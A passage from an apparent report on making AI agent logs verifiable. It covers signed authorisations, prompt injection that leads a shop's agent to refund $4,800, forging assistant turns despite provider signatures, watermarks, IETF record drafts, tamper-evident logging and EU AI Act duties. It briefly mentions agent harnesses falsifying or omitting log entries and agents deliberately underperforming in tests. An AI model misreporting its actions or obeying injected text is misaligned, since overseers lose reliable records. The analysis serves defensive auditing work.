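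The researchers' defence blocked the first two attacks without false alarms by tying each payment lookup to its session and each cart item to the displayed listing. The third attack leaves no mismatch because the description contains no command, the user saw the chosen product, and the cart shows it correctly. The defence can only prompt the user to confirm spending that the signed intent didn't authorise. This attack succeeded against one model from another company only 1.2% of the time, so a model's training can help, but a signature doesn't show whether it helped.

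Narrower permission limits the damage. If the manager had signed "up to $300", the payment tool would have rejected the $4,800 refund. But he may not know the right figure until somebody reads the email, which is the work he wanted to delegate. A developer can also leave the limits out. One of AP2's two sample shopping agents creates mandates with no constraints, and the protocol's software finds no violations when the list of constraints is empty.

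### Stolen keys and reused orders

Signatures don't protect against someone who has stolen the manager's key. The usual precautions are to store the key in hardware that won't release it, replace it regularly and use different keys for different purposes. Peh recommends replacing working keys every 30 to 90 days. In *Authenticated Workflows*, session keys expire automatically and an administrator can revoke a key immediately.

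If the login requires only a password, short-lived keys don't help against someone who has stolen the manager's password, because the system issues the thief a fresh, valid key when he logs in. Revoking a key also creates a problem for auditors, because someone who still has it can sign an order and date it before the theft. An independent timestamp would expose the false date. If the shop discards its old public keys, nobody can check older orders.

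In a replay, an attacker reuses a genuine order without needing a key. Suppose the manager signed a $5,000 limit for a sale last December. If someone copies that order into a conversation today, the signature is still valid because the order hasn't changed. An expiry date prevents replays after the sale, but during the sale someone could still present an order for one refund several times.

To prevent someone from reusing a signed order, the manager can include a number that the payment tool accepts only once. The tool has to store each number until its order expires, and if the shop has two payment servers, they need to share the list. Rajagopalan and Rao give each request a sequence number and a conversation ID, so a copied request fails in another conversation or at a later step. Their example policy also rejects approvals more than five minutes old. Peh's fences can include a time, but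 the published checking procedure doesn't test their age, so the gateway would still accept the order from last December.

AP2's mandates already have expiry times, and *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes further protection against replay. According to Louck and colleagues, this protection uses single-use numbers and adds about 3.8 milliseconds. AP2's mandates also include a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), so nobody can apply them to a different purchase.

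None of these measures would have stopped the refund under the supplier's email. The manager's order was recent, unused and limited to one purchase.

### What a signed order proves in a dispute

If the log contains a validly signed $5,000 limit, an auditor knows that someone with access to the signing key approved those exact words. Linking the key to the manager requires other evidence, such as the key registry, login records and rules on who could use it. According to *Beyond the Mandate*, the signing key in AP2 may belong to the user or to a trusted company that provides the agent. A mandate signed with the company's key is evidence that the company's system treated the purchase as authorised, but not that the user personally signed the mandate.

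*Authenticated Workflows* claims that signers can't later deny their instructions, but its threat model includes attackers who steal private keys. The manager could therefore claim that a thief signed the order, and the signature alone wouldn't disprove that.

The order also doesn't show that the limit was still in force when the agent paid. The manager may have signed a lower limit an hour later, and someone may have removed that order from the log. Numbering the orders would reveal if one was missing from the middle, but not if the latest was missing. The copy that the payment service received when it checked the signature is more reliable, because the manager can't replace it.

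The link from the payment to the manager's order is even weaker evidence of why the agent paid. The agent's software adds that link to record which instruction it filed the refund under, so the link doesn't show which text influenced the model. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) extends signed authorisation through later model calls so that customers can check their bills. Such a record could show which calls the agent made under the manager's order, but not why it made them.

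In the supplier case, the log would accurately show that the manager authorised the refund, because he had signed an order that permitted it. The saved context would also show that a sentence in the email mentioned $4,800 before the agent requested the payment. An investigator could replay the conversation without that sentence to help show whether it caused the payment, but would need the supplier's own copy of the email to find out who wrote it.

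## Provider signatures on model output

A manager's signature can tie an order to his key, but it doesn't cover the lines that a log attributes to the agent. If an employee pays a friend $4,800 by hand and logs it as the agent's tool call, the shop's own signatures can't show that the model never requested the payment. The model's provider generates every real reply, so it could make such forgeries detectable by signing each reply before sending it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already protect their models' reasoning in a similar way. The visible replies and tool calls, which an auditor cares about most, have much weaker protection.

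### Why developers can write the agent's turns

Most providers accept assistant messages from the caller because the harness, not the provider, usually stores the conversation and sends it back with each request. The provider can't distinguish a reply the model wrote from text the developer typed unless it keeps a copy of every reply or marks each one.

Developers also rely on this freedom when they supply sample answers or resume a session from another company's model. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended also writing the start of the model's next reply. This could make the model skip an introduction, use a particular data format or stay in character during role-play.

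Newer Claude models reject these prefilled openings. Anthropic now recommends that developers either use a feature that constrains the output to a set structure or request a format in the system prompt, though a request doesn't guarantee how the reply will start. A single reply from a newer model can therefore no longer combine the developer's text with the model's, but a developer can still invent an entire earlier reply.

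### What Anthropic's signatures cover

Claude's reasoning arrives in "thinking" blocks, separate from its reply. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block has a signature field with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the harness sends a block back, Anthropic's API uses this field to verify that Claude generated the block.

The readable text in the block is a summary by a different model, and many Claude models leave it out by default. If someone types text into a block that arrived without a summary, the API ignores the text and uses the encrypted copy. A saved log could therefore show invented reasoning beside a genuine signature, and the API would still accept the block.

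For Anthropic's newer models, the API also checks that the system prompt, the list of tools and every message before a thinking block are the same as when Claude produced the block. Each block records the previous one, much like an entry in a hash chain. The API rejects a request that fails the check unless the developer has asked it to drop the affected blocks.

The shop's agent might have saved this conversation overnight:

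1. The customer asks for $4,800 back.
2. Thinking block A.
3. Tool call: look up the manager's decision.
4. Tool result: no decision yet.
5. Thinking block B.
6. Reply: the refund needs the manager's approval.

Whether the API would notice an edit the next morning depends on which blocks the harness sends back.

| Edit to the saved conversation | Response from the API |
|---|---|
| Item 4 becomes "Approved by the manager" | Rejects the request, because block B no longer matches |
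| The same edit, with both thinking blocks removed | Accepts the request |
| The same edit, with an instruction to drop mismatched blocks | Accepts the request without block B and can report that it dropped it |
| Item 6 becomes "Your refund is approved" | Accepts the request, because no thinking block comes after item 6 |

The check thus indirectly protects replies and tool calls, as long as a later thinking block remains in the history. A forger can remove that protection by deleting the thinking blocks. Anthropic recommends deleting them as one way for developers to recover from the error.

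Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the check as a defence against distillation, in which someone uses one model's output to train another without permission. A user could edit the text before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Someone who deletes the reasoning gains nothing to train on, so Anthropic has no reason to block the request, although an auditor would want it blocked.

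A successful check also doesn't prove that Claude wrote the earlier messages. Suppose the shop's developer starts a conversation with an invented assistant message that the warehouse has confirmed the order. Claude's next thinking block will be genuine, and the API will bind it to a history that includes the invented message. If nobody changes the history afterwards, the block will pass every later check. The hash chain has the same limitation, since the modified aider's entries were already false when the chain covered them.

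Whether the check applies depends on the model and when the account was created. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, it applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which launched on November 9, 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, though older accounts can turn it on, according to Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5.1.

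### Could an auditor use the check?

An auditor could send a saved conversation back to Anthropic with a new question at the end. If the API rejects it, the error identifies the first thinking block that failed and usually shows what changed. If the API accepts it with the check switched on, the auditor has good evidence that nobody altered the messages before the last thinking block.

Thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that created them or a linked one. If the auditor uses another account, the API drops the blocks and answers anyway, so a request that appears to succeed would prove nothing. The auditor would need to use the shop's account or watch the shop run the test.

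The test also covers only part of a long conversation if Anthropic's servers have summarised the older messages, because the check starts at the most recent summary. Anthropic rejects all requests to retired models, so testing a log after its model is retired depends on finding another model that can read the old blocks. If none can, a dispute over a refund could still be open when the log can no longer be checked.

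A missing block doesn't prove forgery either. Developers can legitimately leave out older reasoning, and a harness that writes its own summary of the conversation may discard all the reasoning.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI can store a model's reasoning on its own servers, and the developer refers to it by an ID. For customers who don't allow storage, OpenAI returns the reasoning encrypted. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the harness sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next request. OpenAI decrypts it in memory, uses it to generate the next response and then discards it.

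OpenAI also checks which organisation an encrypted item came from. In February 2026, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) of LiteLLM, whose software distributes requests among model providers, reported that requests failed when an encrypted item was sent back from a different organisation's account. OpenAI returned an error saying it could not verify the content because the organisation didn't match. A Codex user described the same problem in *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, after switching accounts during a session. Someone replied that the user could remove the reasoning items from the saved conversation.

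OpenAI may still accept tool calls after that removal. In another forum thread, *store: false breaks multi-turn computer-use*, a contributor reported repeated successful tests in which the harness returned a tool call and its result without the original reasoning. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't need the protected reasoning to accept the unprotected record of an action, but the report is weaker evidence than official documentation and concerns only the tool that lets a model operate a computer.

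OpenAI's sample code shows that an encrypted item doesn't authenticate what follows it. When o3 requests the temperature in Paris, the code supplies the number 20 in place of a weather service's answer. The code returns this number with o3's genuine encrypted reasoning, and o3 tells the user that it is about 20 °C in Paris. This is an ordinary shortcut in sample code, but a harness could insert a fabricated approval from a manager in the same way.

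Google's Gemini models return "thought signatures", which are encrypted representations of the model's reasoning attached to parts of a response. According to Google's documentation for Gemini 3, a model family released in November 2025, the API would reject a request if a required signature was missing from a tool call in the current turn. But the documentation also provided placeholder values that bypass this validation, so that developers could bring in a history from another model or insert tool calls that Gemini hadn't made. A tool call in a Gemini history therefore doesn't prove that Gemini requested it.

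| Provider | What the protected field contains | Who can check it | When the API rejects a request | Can someone forge visible replies and tool calls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Encrypted reasoning, tied on newer models to the earlier conversation | Anthropic | When a block isn't genuine or, where the newer check applies, when earlier content has changed | Yes, if no later thinking block remains in the history |
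| OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning | OpenAI | When it can't verify an item, for example because another organisation created it | Yes |
| Google | Encrypted reasoning, attached to parts of a response | Google | On Gemini 3, when a required signature is missing from a current tool call | Yes, including through the documented placeholders |

### Watermarks in visible text

Anthropic has started to mark Claude's visible replies as well, to comply with EU transparency rules. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a watermark, an imperceptible pattern that stays in the text when someone copies it elsewhere. Models launched since August 2, 2026 have the watermark from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones.

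Some outsiders can check the watermark, unlike the signature on a thinking block. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and certain other groups can apply to use Anthropic's detector, which is in private preview. They still have to trust Anthropic's answer, because Anthropic runs the detector.

If a long assistant message attributed to a supported model has no watermark, that is some reason to suspect that a person wrote it. It isn't proof, because heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can also remove the watermark. Watermarks are unreliable in very short passages, so they are unlikely to help with a tool call that contains little more than an order number and $4,800.

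A watermark doesn't prove who wrote a text either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude only to tidy up a human draft could end up with a marked document. A forger could also have Claude write a false confession in a separate conversation, then paste it into the shop's log, where it might carry a genuine watermark. In a dispute like the one over Matplotlib, a watermark could help show that a model had processed the attack, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had ordered it.

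Files have better protection. When Claude generates an image in a supported format, Anthropic attaches signed metadata that anyone can check with a free tool. But the metadata shows only that Claude processed the file, and it can be lost when someone saves the file in another format or takes a screenshot.

### Whether models notice words they didn't write

A model might recognise a false assistant message by itself. Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, tested a simple version of this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked Claude for a word related to a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with a word that didn't fit, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting. When he asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude usually called it a mistake.

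Claude might have rejected "bread" only because it was an odd answer. To test this, Lindsey repeated the conversation and added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations before the word appeared. Claude was then more likely to accept "bread" as its own choice, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. The text was identical in both versions, so Claude's judgment must have depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

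In a related experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's activations without adding any text, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey hadn't planted one. These figures measure detection of altered activations, so they can't be used as a success rate for detecting forged messages.

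Forged messages in a real log would probably be harder to notice than an irrelevant word like "bread", because someone who wants to blame the agent for a refund would write a plausible tool call. Figueroa and Eddings found that reasoning before answering helped models notice fabricated messages in saved sessions, but the models also accepted false authorisations. Even when a model correctly objects to a forged message, its objection has limited value as evidence, because the harness records it and could delete it along with the question.

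### Signatures that anyone could check

A court cannot verify Anthropic's signature field independently, because Anthropic tells developers to treat its contents as opaque and only the API can verify them. A judge could ask Anthropic to run the check, but would then be relying on the company's statement. Anthropic may not provide such a statement to a journalist who receives a leaked conversation.

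If the provider used an ordinary digital signature instead, anyone with its public key could check a conversation without the provider's help, even after the model's retirement. For this to be useful, the signature should cover what went into the model as well as what came out. A simple design would sign a receipt for each call:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(\text{input}) \,\|\, H(\text{output}) \,\|\, \text{model} \,\|\, \text{time},\; K_{\text{provider}}\big)$$

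Here $H$ is a hash function and $K_{\text{provider}}$ is the provider's secret key. The provider would not have to publish or store the conversation, since the shop could store the text and the receipts.

These receipts could also expose assistant messages that the developer wrote. Suppose the input to the shop's third model call contains two earlier assistant messages. An auditor would look for each among the outputs in the first two receipts. If the refund request isn't there, the shop would have to produce another receipt or explain where the message came from. It might have a good explanation, such as an earlier session with another company's model.

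If a provider signs only the output, someone can tell the model to repeat a finished text, withhold that instruction, and publish the text with a valid signature. If the signature also covers a hash of the input, a reader can ask the publisher for the input that matches it. The publisher can refuse, but the reader will know that part of the exchange is missing.

### Proof without the provider's help

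The shop's connection to its provider is already encrypted, and the encryption detects changes to messages in transit. But a recording of the connection wouldn't prove to an outsider what the provider sent, because both ends share the same secret keys and the shop could have forged the provider's half. Message authentication codes have this weakness in any dispute between the two parties that share a key.

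*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2020) and the open-source project TLSNotary avoid the problem without requiring the provider to change anything. They split the client's keys between the client and a second party. The two run the connection together, so the client can't forge the server's replies alone. The client can then reveal selected parts of the session and prove they are genuine, while hiding its password and customers' details.

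The second party has to take part during the call, so the method can't authenticate an old log. Other people also have to trust that the second party didn't help the client cheat. The joint computation uses much more data than an ordinary connection, and the amount grows with the size of the request. This makes the method a poor fit for agents, which usually resend their entire history at every step. TLSNotary was still alpha software in 2025.

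Attested inference runs the model's software in a protected part of a computer and uses remote attestation to identify that software. The hardware signs the software's fingerprint together with a new public key, and the software signs the model's inputs and outputs with the matching secret key. A reader can check both signatures to see which program produced the reply.

This protection slows models down only a little. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared language models on Nvidia's H100 chips with and without it, and measured an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for the largest models. The method works best with open models, because outsiders can compute the expected fingerprint themselves. For a closed model, outsiders could see that the fingerprint had stayed the same, but they would have to rely on the provider to say which model it belonged to.

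The machine's owner can also defeat the hardware's protections. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used a cheap device, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the keys that Intel chips use for attestation. Someone with such a key could vouch for software that never ran. This is a bigger risk when the shop whose log is in dispute keeps the machine than when an independent cloud company does.

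### Genuine replies, selectively published

A valid receipt for both input and output still leaves the publisher free to choose which conversation to show. The VCT proposal considers selective disclosure within a single conversation, but it can also happen across many conversations. If a model has a 1% chance of making an outrageous statement in reply to an ordinary question, someone who asks 300 times has a good chance of getting it at least once:

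$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The publisher could present that one reply with its full prompt and a valid signature, and a reader might think the model always behaves that way. Receipts numbered in sequence for each account would show that there were 299 others, unless the publisher had spread the attempts over several accounts. While the model is still available, readers can also ask it the same question repeatedly and estimate how often it gives the same answer.

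## Draft internet standards for verifiable agent records

Even with signed receipts from the provider, a stranger who wants to check the furniture shop's log needs to know how to read it and whose keys to check it against. Each harness has its own log format. In early 2026, two proposals for a common format reached the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed record of a whole conversation, and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of short records, one for each action.

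### The status of the two drafts

Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than standards. An Internet-Draft expires after at most six months unless its authors replace it, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite one except as "work in progress".

The first version of the conversation format appeared in February 2026 and expired on August 29. Birkholz and colleagues dated the nearly identical second version August 31, so it can remain active until about the end of February 2027. The first version of Sharif's draft is dated March 29, and the second, dated August 19, expires on February 19, 2027.

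Both drafts have "Standards Track" in their headings, but this is only the status their authors intend. The IETF's status page for Sharif's first version lists it as an individual draft with no intended status in the IETF's permanent document series.

At the IETF 125 meeting in Shenzhen, Birkholz and colleagues asked the IETF to find a working group for their draft. They preferred a new group, with the existing group for vCon, a container format for conversations, as the alternative. The August version's filename still contains Birkholz's name, where drafts adopted by a working group normally have "ietf", so apparently neither group had adopted it by then.

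### What a conversation record contains

The first of the draft's seven goals is that the recording someone presents should match the conversation that took place. Birkholz and colleagues also want to let people translate logs from different companies into one format and use the records to find unauthorised tool calls or agents that deliberately did badly in tests.

Each record names the model and its provider and contains an ordered list of entries. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, reasoning, or a system event, such as a change of permissions. A tool call and its result can share an ID. A reasoning entry can hold encrypted text, since some providers return reasoning only in that form.

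A coding agent's record can also list the files that changed and show which lines came from which conversation and whether a person, an AI or both wrote them. A hash of the lines helps a reader find them again after later edits move them. Birkholz and colleagues say they haven't yet tested this part on real sessions.

Several things an auditor would want are optional, including the time of each entry, the content of a message and the name of the program that made the record. A record of the $4,800 refund could follow the format without showing when the agent requested the payment, even though the draft lists timestamps as a requirement common to most of the regulations and standards it reviews.

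### From the shop's computer to a stranger

The table follows one record of the refund conversation, assuming that the shop uses every protection the draft mentions.

| Step | Who holds the secret key | Whom the stranger has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A recorder writes down the conversation | Nobody, because the record has no signature yet | The recorder and the harness that supplies its data |
| The shop signs the finished record | The shop | The shop, for any change made before signing |
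| Hardware vouches for the recorder | The chip or another trusted component | The chip's maker and whoever reviewed the recorder's code |
| A transparency service registers the record and issues a receipt | The service | The service, for the time and for keeping a single list |
| The stranger checks the signatures and the receipt | Nobody, because checking needs only public keys | Whoever supplied the public keys |

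The draft doesn't specify who should sign, so it could be the shop, the harness's developer or a separate company. The signer can't sign until the conversation ends or reaches a defined checkpoint. If a conversation stays open overnight without a checkpoint, the shop's manager can change $500 to $5,000 in the record, and the signature will then cover the false figure.

The signature covers both the record and a header that identifies the signer. A second header gives the session ID, the agent's vendor and the start and end times, so that people can sort records without opening them. The signature doesn't cover this second header, so someone could change its dates and the signature would still verify. Anyone checking the record should therefore rely on the dates inside it.

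Remote attestation is the least developed step. A record can include its recorder's name and version, but any program can fill in those fields. Hardware could support the claimed identity by signing the recorder's fingerprint, as in attested inference. Birkholz and colleagues cite the IETF's general attestation architecture as the way to do this, but they don't define a field for the hardware's evidence or specify which programs that evidence should cover.

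For the receipt, the draft relies on another IETF project, a design for transparency services that was also still a draft when cited. Such a service keeps an append-only log of signed records. Its receipt is a signed object showing that the service has registered the record, and the shop can attach it to the record afterwards. Like an independent timestamp, the receipt shows that the signed record existed by a certain date. Without one, according to the draft, a signer can dispute when the signature was made or claim that someone stole the key.

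At the end, the stranger knows that the shop's key signed these exact words and that the service had registered them by a certain time. Birkholz and colleagues promised more in their slides for the Shenzhen meeting: "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". But they warn in their own draft that a valid signature doesn't guarantee a truthful record. The IETF slides from July 2026, *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, correct the claim and describe a signature as proof only of who signed.

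### Sharif's chain of actions

Sharif's format keeps much less text. Each action produces a record with twelve required fields. These identify the record, the session, the agent and the agent's version, and give the time, the type of action, its details and its outcome. Another field rates the agent's proof of identity from L0 (none) to L4. Two fields link the record to the previous one by its ID and SHA-256 fingerprint. The software arranges a record's fields in a standard way before hashing them, so the same content always gives the same fingerprint.

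Signatures are optional, so a log can meet the requirements with only an unsigned hash chain. Anyone who controls the file can rebuild such a chain, as with the toy chain for the refund log. Timestamps from an outside authority are also optional, and Sharif recommends them only for agents rated L3 or L4.

The twelfth field states whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif added it in the August version because a log written afterwards can't show that a check happened in time to stop the action. If a policy check blocks a refund, the record of the refusal has to come before any attempt to pay.

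An auditor could misunderstand how this field changes the meaning of the others. In a record written before the action, the outcome "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed. If the shop's computer crashed after writing that record but before issuing the refund, the log would still show "success".

Sharif also writes that such a record "proves" that the decision came before the action, but it shows only that the recorder filled in the field that way. A harness could pay first, then write both records and label one as earlier. An outside timestamp on the first record would be better evidence if the payment service's own records showed that the money moved later.

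### Who wrote the operator's message?

Neither format has a label for the operator's messages. The next table shows how each would store the six lines of the refund log.

| Line in the refund log | Birkholz and colleagues | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing instruction from the operator | "User" message | Optional hash of the input |
| 2. The customer's request | "User" message | Optional hash of the input |
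| 3. New refund limit from the operator | "User" message or system event | Optional hash of the input |
| 4. The agent requests the refund | Tool call | Tool call |
| 5. The payment service accepts it | Tool result | Tool response |
| 6. The agent's reply | "Assistant" message | Optional hash of the output |

In the first format, a message is either "user" or "assistant", and Birkholz and colleagues count system prompts as user input. The manager's instruction and the customer's request could therefore have the same label. Birkholz and colleagues also suggest recording changes to the system prompt as system events, so two recorders might store line 3 differently.

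Many regulations and standards require logs to identify who did what. The draft addresses this by pointing to a field called "contributor", but that field describes only who wrote lines of code. Its possible values are human, AI, mixed and unknown, so it can't name the manager.

None of Sharif's seven action types covers messages. An auditor who already has the text of line 3 could at best hash the whole input and check it against the record. When a person overrides the agent, the record can include the person's pseudonym or job title and their reason. But the recorder writes those details, and the optional signature on the whole record isn't that person's.

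Both formats therefore show only what the recorder reported about the operator. The shop could add the manager's own signature to either record, since both allow extra information. But neither draft defines a field for that signature, so a stranger's software wouldn't be set up to check it.

### A working system with measurements

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds and measures a related system that implements neither draft. The system comes closer than the drafts to identifying the operator, because each entry has a field for human approval. The paper recommends that in real use this field contain the approver's signature on the specific action. Other fields hold the action the model proposed, the policy checks, what ran, what changed and which sources the agent had read. The entries omit the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid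 customers to log it.

The system links entries in a hash chain and collects them in batches, usually of 100. For each batch $t$, it computes the root $M_t$ of a Merkle tree and combines it with the result for the previous batch:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

It then stores the 32-byte value $R_t$ on a public blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous value. The conversation stays off the blockchain. Anyone who later receives an entry and its Merkle proof can check them against the public value.

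The researchers tested four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. In a fork, the forger produces a second version of the log with a different ending.

| Tampering | Detected with a hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With public values added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
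| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. It caught the other 90% of edits, so the forger must not have recomputed the later fingerprints, since a rebuilt chain would have passed. The fork is the more realistic test. Both versions were consistent, and only the values on the blockchain showed which one was false. These results confirm that the program works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would catch real forgers.

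Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes. These figures are totals, although the paper's summary describes roughly the same figures as the added overhead. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and used 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the system prepares a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. In five real coding sessions, with only 38 events in total, the median increase was about 14 microseconds.

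Publishing the values for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected these costs from 100 transactions on a test network. At one event per second, batches of this size leave up to 100 seconds of activity without a public value, and an intruder could rewrite those entries undetected. Batches of ten would reduce this period to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

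A transparency service could serve much the same purpose as a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the parties to a dispute would have to agree on a service beforehand, whereas anyone can read a public blockchain. They concede that a service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties do agree, and they didn't test one for comparison.

The blockchain's advantage is also smaller than it sounds, because the stranger still has to learn from the shop which blockchain account belongs to the shop's recorder. Unless the shop had published the account in advance, it could run two recorders under different accounts and later present whichever log suited it.

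### Compromised recorders and missing entries

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that controls its own recording can leave out or falsify entries. The Hearsay study's modified harness did both, and its hash chain still verified. The obvious remedy is to separate the recorder from the agent. When they are different programs, Sharif requires the record to name the recorder, but that name is only a claim, as is the recorder field in the other draft.

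*AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), another Internet-Draft, gives the signing key to the platform that runs the log, so an agent can't sign a false record about itself. This would have helped against OpenAI's agents if the platform had received its information from a source they couldn't tamper with. It wouldn't help against the shop's manager if the shop also ran the platform.

Another draft, the IETF's *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, has each system that takes part in a task keep its own records, and makes attestation optional. For example, the shop and the payment service would each record the refund. An auditor could compare the two records if both contained enough detail to match them.

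Missing entries are harder to deal with. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log. They suggest making a bypass harder by running the gateway for tool calls in attested hardware. They haven't built this, and the agent would also need to have no other route to the tools.

The shop could also adopt a rule from Sharif's draft, which requires systems that EU law classes as high-risk to record any action that changes something outside the agent before taking it. If a refund then appeared in the payment service's records without a matching earlier entry, either a record would be missing or the payment would have been made some other way.

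### Erasing personal data without breaking the log

If a customer asks the shop to erase his personal data and the shop deletes his words from a hash chain, the fingerprints no longer match, and a stranger can't tell a lawful deletion from tampering.

Sharif reduces the problem by storing hashes instead of the customer's words. If the shop still has to delete a record, it replaces the content with a "tombstone" that carries the old record's fingerprint. The next record refers to that fingerprint, so keeping it preserves the chain. A stranger can see that the shop removed something but can't tell whether it did so to protect privacy or to hide an embarrassing payment.

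An optional fingerprint of the full original content can remain after the deletion. A customer who kept an exact copy could use the fingerprint to prove that the copy matches what the shop recorded. But someone could also use the fingerprint to guess what the shop erased. If the only unknown part was a six-digit order number, a computer could hash all one million possibilities and find the match almost immediately. Adding a secret random value before hashing would prevent this, as long as the shop erased that value too.

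Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content and keep it outside the chain. To erase it, the shop destroys the key, which makes every remaining copy unreadable without changing the log. The system derives its keys in two steps:

$$K_t = \text{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another, $K_t$ is the key for batch $t$, and $k_{t,i}$ is the key for event $i$ in that batch. Deleting $k_{t,i}$ has no effect while $K_t$ exists, because anyone with $K_t$ can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues point this out and say the shop must destroy or replace the batch's key material.

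However, anyone with the master secret can recompute $K_t$ using the same formula. To erase one customer's words for good, the shop would also have to replace the master secret and re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep. Using a separate random key for each event would avoid this, but the shop would have to store all the keys. The researchers don't claim that destroying a key meets the EU's data protection rules. They say that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

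### Keeping prompts secret

A complete record may also expose passwords, trade secrets or the shop's standing instructions. Birkholz and colleagues recommend software that removes common kinds of sensitive text and lets operators choose which types of entry to record, but leaving things out conflicts with the aim of a complete record. A shop could omit every tool result and still follow the format. Unless the shop had published its policy beforehand, a stranger couldn't tell whether it was protecting privacy or hiding something.

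Encryption lets the shop keep everything and reveal only part of it. In the Flight Recorder, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only the keys for those three. But a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. In the format of Birkholz and colleagues, the unprotected summary shows the session's ID, the agent's vendor and the times even when the records are encrypted.

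*vCon Agent Session*, an IETF draft, extends the vCon group's container to hold both the conversation that people saw and the agent's internal session. It stores the visible messages as ordinary dialogue, with the agent as one of the parties, and the tool calls and reasoning as a record in the format of Birkholz and colleagues. The container's existing rules on consent and redaction apply to both parts, which provides another way to withhold part of a record.

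One signature over a whole session makes redaction difficult, because removing any entry invalidates the signature. The IETF slides therefore recommend a single record of the whole session for archives, but a separate record for each tool call when someone may need to redact or disclose only part of the session. If each tool call's record has its own signature, the shop can remove the one that contains a customer's address and leave the others verifiable, though it would have to sign the shortened container again. A stranger could check every remaining record, but would need the original container, or a receipt for it, to find out how many records the shop had removed.

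## Logging duties in the EU AI Act and disputes over responsibility

No company has to use either of these draft formats, but the European Union's AI Act will require logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The furniture shop's refund agent probably fits neither group, so the Act would let the shop decide what to log. If the shop also used an agent to screen job applicants, the logging duties would apply to that agent.

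### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. According to the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the company behind it monitor it after release, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

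The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For every other system, companies have to work out which events to log. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, suggests logging each run of the model, which can help developers find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour.

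As adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Claude Code deletes its session files after 30 days by default, so a deployer that relied on those files would have to change the setting.

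The Act's "deployer" is the operator, but its "provider" is whoever develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. If the shop built its recruitment agent on a Claude model, the shop would be both provider and deployer of that agent. It would have to retain the logs it controls, even if Anthropic had copies of the model calls.

None of the three articles mentions signatures, hash chains or any other protection against later changes, and none requires proof of who wrote an instruction. The closest requirement is that a biometric system must identify the people who verified a match, but a program can record a name without proving that the person was there. A text file that the shop's manager can edit would seem to satisfy the wording of Article 12. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle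 a particular claim about a system, or who should write them.

The logging duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved their start to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems.

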